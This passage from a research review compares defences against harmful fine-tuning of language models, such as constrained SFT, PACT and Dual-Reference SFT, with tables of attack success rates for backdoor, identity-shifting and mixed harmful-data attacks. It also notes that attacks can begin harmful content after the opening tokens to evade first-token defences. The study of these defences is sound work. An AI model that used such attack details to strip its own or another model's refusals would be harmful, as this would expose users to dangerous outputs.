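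*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* claims an improvement of 20.41% over the best earlier defence. It also gives a theorem that limits how much more harmful the trained model can become than the original. The limit depends on the chunk size and the guardrail's errors, so a less accurate guardrail gives a weaker guarantee.

A good guardrail does not help when the data is harmless. The score stayed near 1 throughout the GSM8K answers, and when the score is exactly 1, the loss is the same as in standard SFT. If chat summaries also score near 1, the method would train on them almost exactly as standard SFT does, so it might weaken refusals as standard SFT did on Samsum.

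### How far position can stand in for content

A token's position is a good substitute for its content when a model refuses in its first few words and the harmful answers comply in theirs. Most of the attacks in these papers fit this pattern, and so does the vocabulary on PACT's lists. A provider can then protect the refusal without a guardrail, an unsafe reference model or a list of words. Position becomes unreliable when the harmful part starts later, and the refusal-first examples show that an attacker can easily arrange this.

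The advantage reverses when the training data is harmless, because TOSS and dynamic safety shaping depend on recognising harm in the text, and a chat summary contains none. A constraint on the first tokens doesn't depend on recognising harm, although on Samsum it preserved refusals only with warm-up. PACT doesn't need harmful-looking data either, because it protects the model's own refusal words. But its only test on harmless data used a task that did no damage under ordinary training, so we don't know whether PACT would prevent such damage.

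None of these studies cleanly separates position from content. One test would be to apply PACT's penalty only at positions 1 to 5 in one run and only from position 6 onwards in another. If the first run kept nearly all the protection, the word list would matter mainly because of where those words occur. Another test would be to apply constrained SFT's tight settings to the tokens with the highest TOSS scores, wherever they are, and compare the result with that from the usual five positions. Without such tests, the gains of the newer methods could come from choosing better tokens, from a stronger penalty or, in PACT's case, from a better reference.

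## How well did the constraint hold up on newer models and in other teams' tests?

In 2024, constrained SFT held the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4.6% after training on harmful examples. Other teams have since used it as a baseline for their own defences, on models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The two teams that give detailed results disagree sharply. After harmful fine-tuning with the constraint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 80.0% of HarmBench requests harmfully in one team's test and 6.8% in the other's.

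### When a tenth of the training data is harmful

The 80.0% comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared constrained SFT with PACT, their method for protecting refusal words. Each run used 4,500 examples of an ordinary task and 500 harmful examples. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench and the accuracy on the ordinary task.

| Model and task | ASR, standard SFT | ASR, constrained SFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, standard SFT | Accuracy, constrained SFT |
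|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 94.5% | 80.0% | 56.6% | 81.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 95.0% | 45.5% | 87.2% | 95.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AGNEWS | 95.0% | 45.5% | 83.2% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.0% | 78.5% | 73.4% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 86.0% | 42.5% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 77.0% | 34.5% | 42.8% | 46.4% | 43.7% |

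The constraint helped in all six cases, but the best result was still an ASR of about one in three. Halving the harmful data made little difference. On AGNEWS, the ASR was 45.5% with 500 harmful examples, 42.0% with 250 and 7.5% with none.

Two other older defences were even less consistent. Safe LoRA projects the weight updates onto directions associated with safety, and AsFT penalises updates that leave those directions. With Safe LoRA, the ASR was 9.0% for Llama-3.1-8B but 95.0% for Qwen on both classification tasks. With AsFT, it was 7.0% for Llama-3.2-1B and 95.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the three defences, constrained SFT had the lowest ASR in three of the six cases and the highest in two.

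The constraint's effect on GSM8K accuracy varied by model. Constrained Qwen ended slightly below where it started, but the constrained Llama-3.1 and Gemma models scored two to three points higher than the ones trained with standard SFT. Wang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the method substantially degrades performance on this task.

The untouched Qwen model's starting score of 56.6% on GSM8K is also suspicious, because Goel and colleagues, who developed adaptive regularization, measured 89.2% for the same model. A gap that large before any training probably comes from differences in how the teams prompt the model and extract its final answer. Much of Qwen's apparent gain from ordinary training may therefore be a change in how it presents its answers, which a constraint on the opening could easily prevent. In Goel and colleagues' tests, training on GSM8K lowered the accuracy of four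 of the five models, and constrained SFT scored higher than standard SFT for all five.

### When all of it is harmful

Goel and colleagues repeated the three attacks from 2024 on five models, training for 20 passes through the data. They used 300 harmful examples, 100 "obedient agent" examples for identity shifting, and 300 backdoor examples, half of which included the trigger words. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI, with the trigger present for the backdoor attack.

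| Model | Before | Harmful examples, standard | Harmful examples, constrained | Identity shifting, standard | Identity shifting, constrained | Backdoor, standard | Backdoor, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 19.7% | 2.7% | 91.7% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 94.7% | 42.3% |
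| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 93.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 20.7% | 16.5% | 90.3% | 44.3% |

On harmful examples, these results come close to those from 2024. They are more impressive than they look, because the training examples came from HEx-PHI itself (300 requests in the version used here). The models had seen harmful answers to the test requests 20 times and still mostly refused. The protection also carried over to other test sets. On HarmBench, an average of 10.9% of the five models' answers were harmful, compared with 85.3% after standard SFT.

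The backdoor results are much worse than in 2024. With the constraint, the trigger worked on more than 40% of requests in three models, compared with 10.9% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Gemma in the earlier tests. The Phi-3.5-mini result isn't evidence that the constraint worked, because the backdoor barely took hold in that model even with standard SFT.

Identity shifting was a weak attack this time, and the constraint did little for either Qwen model. After training on harmless GSM8K data, the constraint lowered the ASR of four models, but Qwen2.5-3B had a higher ASR with it (20.0%) than with standard SFT (14.0%). The Qwen models did worse than the Llama models in most of these comparisons, which may mean that less of their safety depends on the first five tokens.

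Small differences between these figures mean little. The same untouched Qwen2.5-7B has an ASR of 4.1% in the harmful-examples test and 17.0% in the backdoor test, which used 150 of the HEx-PHI requests.

The results for harmful examples mixed into Alpaca have a stranger problem. Goel and colleagues varied the harmful share from 1% to 9% and report rates between 3.3% and 12.0% for constrained SFT. In 14 of the 15 comparisons with adaptive regularization on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the constrained rate is higher by exactly 4.00 percentage points. Separate training runs would almost never produce such a pattern, and Goel and colleagues don't explain it. Until someone explains the pattern or repeats the runs, these results are poor evidence for either method, including the 2.7% for adaptive regularization on Qwen2.5-7B.

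The comparison with LookAhead Tuning, described earlier, was a third retest. There the constraint did barely better than standard SFT on harmless chat summaries.

### What could explain the gap?

The three teams trained in very different ways. The step counts below follow from the number of examples, the batch size and the number of passes.

| | Qi and colleagues | Goel and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
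|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 100 | 300 | 500, among 4,500 ordinary ones |
| Passes through the data | 25 | 20 | 3 |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 | 2 |
| Gradient steps | about 50 | about 750 | about 7,500 |
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$ (Llama-2) | $1\times10^{-4}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| Weights trained | all | all, for constrained SFT | LoRA, rank 8 |
| Judge | GPT-4, score 5 only | GPT-4 or gpt-oss-20b | Llama Guard 3 |

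**Low-rank updates.** LoRA alone is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 70 points, even though the constraint was designed for full training. In Goel and colleagues' tests with 300 harmful examples, the constrained ASR with LoRA was within 2.4 points of the ASR with full training on every model, and LoRA did slightly better on the two Qwen models.

Training for more steps should do more damage, because the constraint slows harmful learning but doesn't reverse it. With AdamW, multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough idea of how far the weights could move. If the rates stayed constant, the product is about 0.001 for the 2024 attack, 0.075 for Goel and colleagues and 0.225 for Wang and colleagues. This could help explain why the newer results are worse than the old ones, but it explains less of the difference between the two newer teams, whose products differ only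 by a factor of three. Goel and colleagues also showed their models harmful answers 6,000 times in total, compared with 1,500 times for Wang and colleagues.

**Warm-up and learning rate.** Neither newer team mentions warm-up in its training settings, and leaving it out raised the ASR on Llama-2 from 4.6% to 29.1% in 2024. Even the original ten-step warm-up would do less with small batches, because ten steps cover 640 examples at a batch size of 64 but only 20 at a batch size of 2. In the mixed data, about two of those 20 would be harmful. The model would then train on many harmful answers at the full learning rate while it had hardly changed and the constraint was therefore still weak.

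A high learning rate makes those early steps larger. Goel and colleagues tested a range of rates on Qwen2.5-3B. At the higher rates, safety fell sharply under constrained SFT, while their own method stayed stable.

Harmless examples mixed into the fine-tuning data could weaken the constraint's effect by moving the shared weights. Only the experiment with the repeated 4.00-point difference could have tested this with the second team's settings. Wang and colleagues always mixed their harmful examples with task examples, so their results don't show what the harmful examples would have done alone.

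Wang and colleagues' results depend heavily on the test set. With the same judge, the same constrained Qwen model scored 80.0% on HarmBench and 10.9% on StrongREJECT. The ranking of the tasks by damage also changed. GSM8K did far more damage than the two classification tasks on HarmBench, but slightly less than either on StrongREJECT.

Their JailbreakBench figures may understate how often the models complied with harmful requests. No model in the main comparisons scored above 54.5%, even when it complied with 95% of HarmBench. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones, and nearly all the rates are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 requests. If the team tested on both halves, the constrained Qwen model's 30.5% means that it complied with roughly 60% of the harmful requests.

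Both teams used HarmBench and got opposite results, so the benchmark can't explain the difference on its own. Their judges may differ in strictness. Llama Guard only labels an answer safe or unsafe, so a partly helpful harmful answer can count as a success for the attack. The 2024 tests counted only answers with the maximum score of 5. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that this rule may be "overly optimistic", and its own defence had a higher ASR when answers scoring 4 also counted. A constrained model that hedges in its first sentence and then gives most of the harmful answer would have a lower ASR if only 5s counted.

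Both newer teams used constrained SFT as a baseline for a competing method of their own, and neither describes searching for good $\beta_t$ values for it. Wang and colleagues don't give the values they used. The original settings suited two models with very regular refusals, so they may need adjusting for other models.

Papers differ in how they choose settings for rival defences. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tried eight settings for one rival defence and searched over two parameters for another. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, copied rivals' settings from the original papers wherever they could, although their main test is unusually harsh, with half the training data harmful and 20 passes through it. Copied settings can make a method look bad simply because the new test uses a different batch size, though they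 are easy to defend as neutral.

The teams tested a few of these factors separately (LoRA, the learning rate and, in 2024, warm-up), but nobody has started from one newer team's setup and changed it step by step into the other's. The most likely explanation is a combination of long training in tiny batches, a missing or ineffective warm-up and a stricter judge. Checking this would take little compute. It would mean running the original code on the mixed GSM8K data with two or three warm-up lengths, then scoring the same answers with both judges.

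These three retests also cover a narrow range of models. The largest has 9 billion parameters, the newest came out in 2024, and none writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Limits that better settings won't remove

The design has some weaknesses. The constraint is loose after position 5, so the method relies on the model refusing before then. Goel and colleagues point out that in some aligned models, safety may not depend mainly on the first tokens.

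An, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*. They argue that the method becomes less reliable when harmful material appears later in a training answer, because Qi and colleagues chose the $\beta_t$ values by hand for harmful answers that begin at position 1. They report that their experiments confirm this.

Their alternative, Dual-Reference SFT, keeps the general form of the constrained loss but chooses its targets by content. It compares two fixed models, the aligned one and a copy that harmful training has made unsafe. With $\pi_p$ for the aligned model's probability of the training token and $\pi_n$ for the unsafe model's, they define

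$$\eta = 1 - 4\,\text{clip}\left(\sigma(\log\pi_p - \log\pi_n)\right)$$

where the clipping keeps the sigmoid between 0 and 0.5. The token's ordinary gradient is then multiplied by

$$(1-\eta)\;\sigma\left(\beta(\eta\, r_n - r_p)\right)$$

Here $r_p$ and $r_n$ are the log ratios of the trained model's probability to each reference model's. When the two reference models give a token the same probability, $\eta$ is $-1$ and, for a small $\beta$, the weight is close to 1. If the aligned model gives a token a hundredth of the unsafe model's probability, $\eta$ is about 0.96 and the weight is about 0.02.

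The weight in Dual-Reference SFT is small from the first step because it depends on the difference between two fixed models. In constrained SFT, the weight falls only after the trained model has changed, so Dual-Reference SFT should depend less on warm-up. However, it needs an unsafe reference model that can detect the kinds of harm in the customer's data.

An and colleagues found that in ordinary harmful answers, suppression was strongest on the early tokens. A method that ignores position therefore selected mostly the same tokens as the fixed settings, which supports using position as a shortcut when the harmful answer starts at the beginning of the response.

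Researchers have also built fine-tuning attacks specifically to get past defences that protect the first tokens, and some have succeeded, according to *No, of Course I Can!* (2025). Qi and colleagues had presented their methods as "an initial step for improving robustness" and acknowledged that these might not be a perfect defence.

A second limitation is that the constrained SFT loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses. Entesari and Fazlyab add such a check to training, using 5,000 examples of safe answers. In their main setting, at most 5% of those answers may increase in loss by more than 0.1, which means losing about a tenth of their probability. They limit the share of bad cases because the average increase can stay small even when a few answers get much worse. If the loss rises by 10 on 1% of the safe answers and doesn't change on the rest, the average increase is only 0.1,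 but the model has nearly stopped giving that 1%. In practice they enforce a smoother and stricter version of this limit, estimated on small batches, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold. A provider who uses constrained SFT has to test for such failures after training.

The third limit, mentioned earlier, is that anyone who has the weights can train without the constraint.

### What a provider would have to do

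Qi and colleagues suggested that companies selling fine-tuning consider objectives like theirs, and named OpenAI's fine-tuning service as an example of where one might be used. Their paper doesn't report that any company had adopted one.

Constrained SFT would need only modest extra computing resources. Goel and colleagues measured no extra training time but twice the peak memory, because they kept the aligned model loaded alongside the one in training. Storing the aligned model's token probabilities in advance would avoid most of the extra memory use. Setting up constrained SFT for many customers would be harder, because they choose different models, tasks and sometimes batch sizes, and the retests suggest that one fixed set of $\beta_t$ values and ten warm-up steps won't suit them all.

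A provider could also protect the opening after training. *No, of Course I Can!* tested a defence in which the original aligned model writes the first 15 tokens of each answer and the fine-tuned model writes the rest. Against earlier attacks that use harmless-looking data, this reduced the ASR about as much as filtering the answers with Llama Guard. It requires no change to the loss, but the provider has to run two models. It would also defeat the purpose of fine-tuning for tasks with very short answers, such as labelling news articles, because the original model would write the whole answer.
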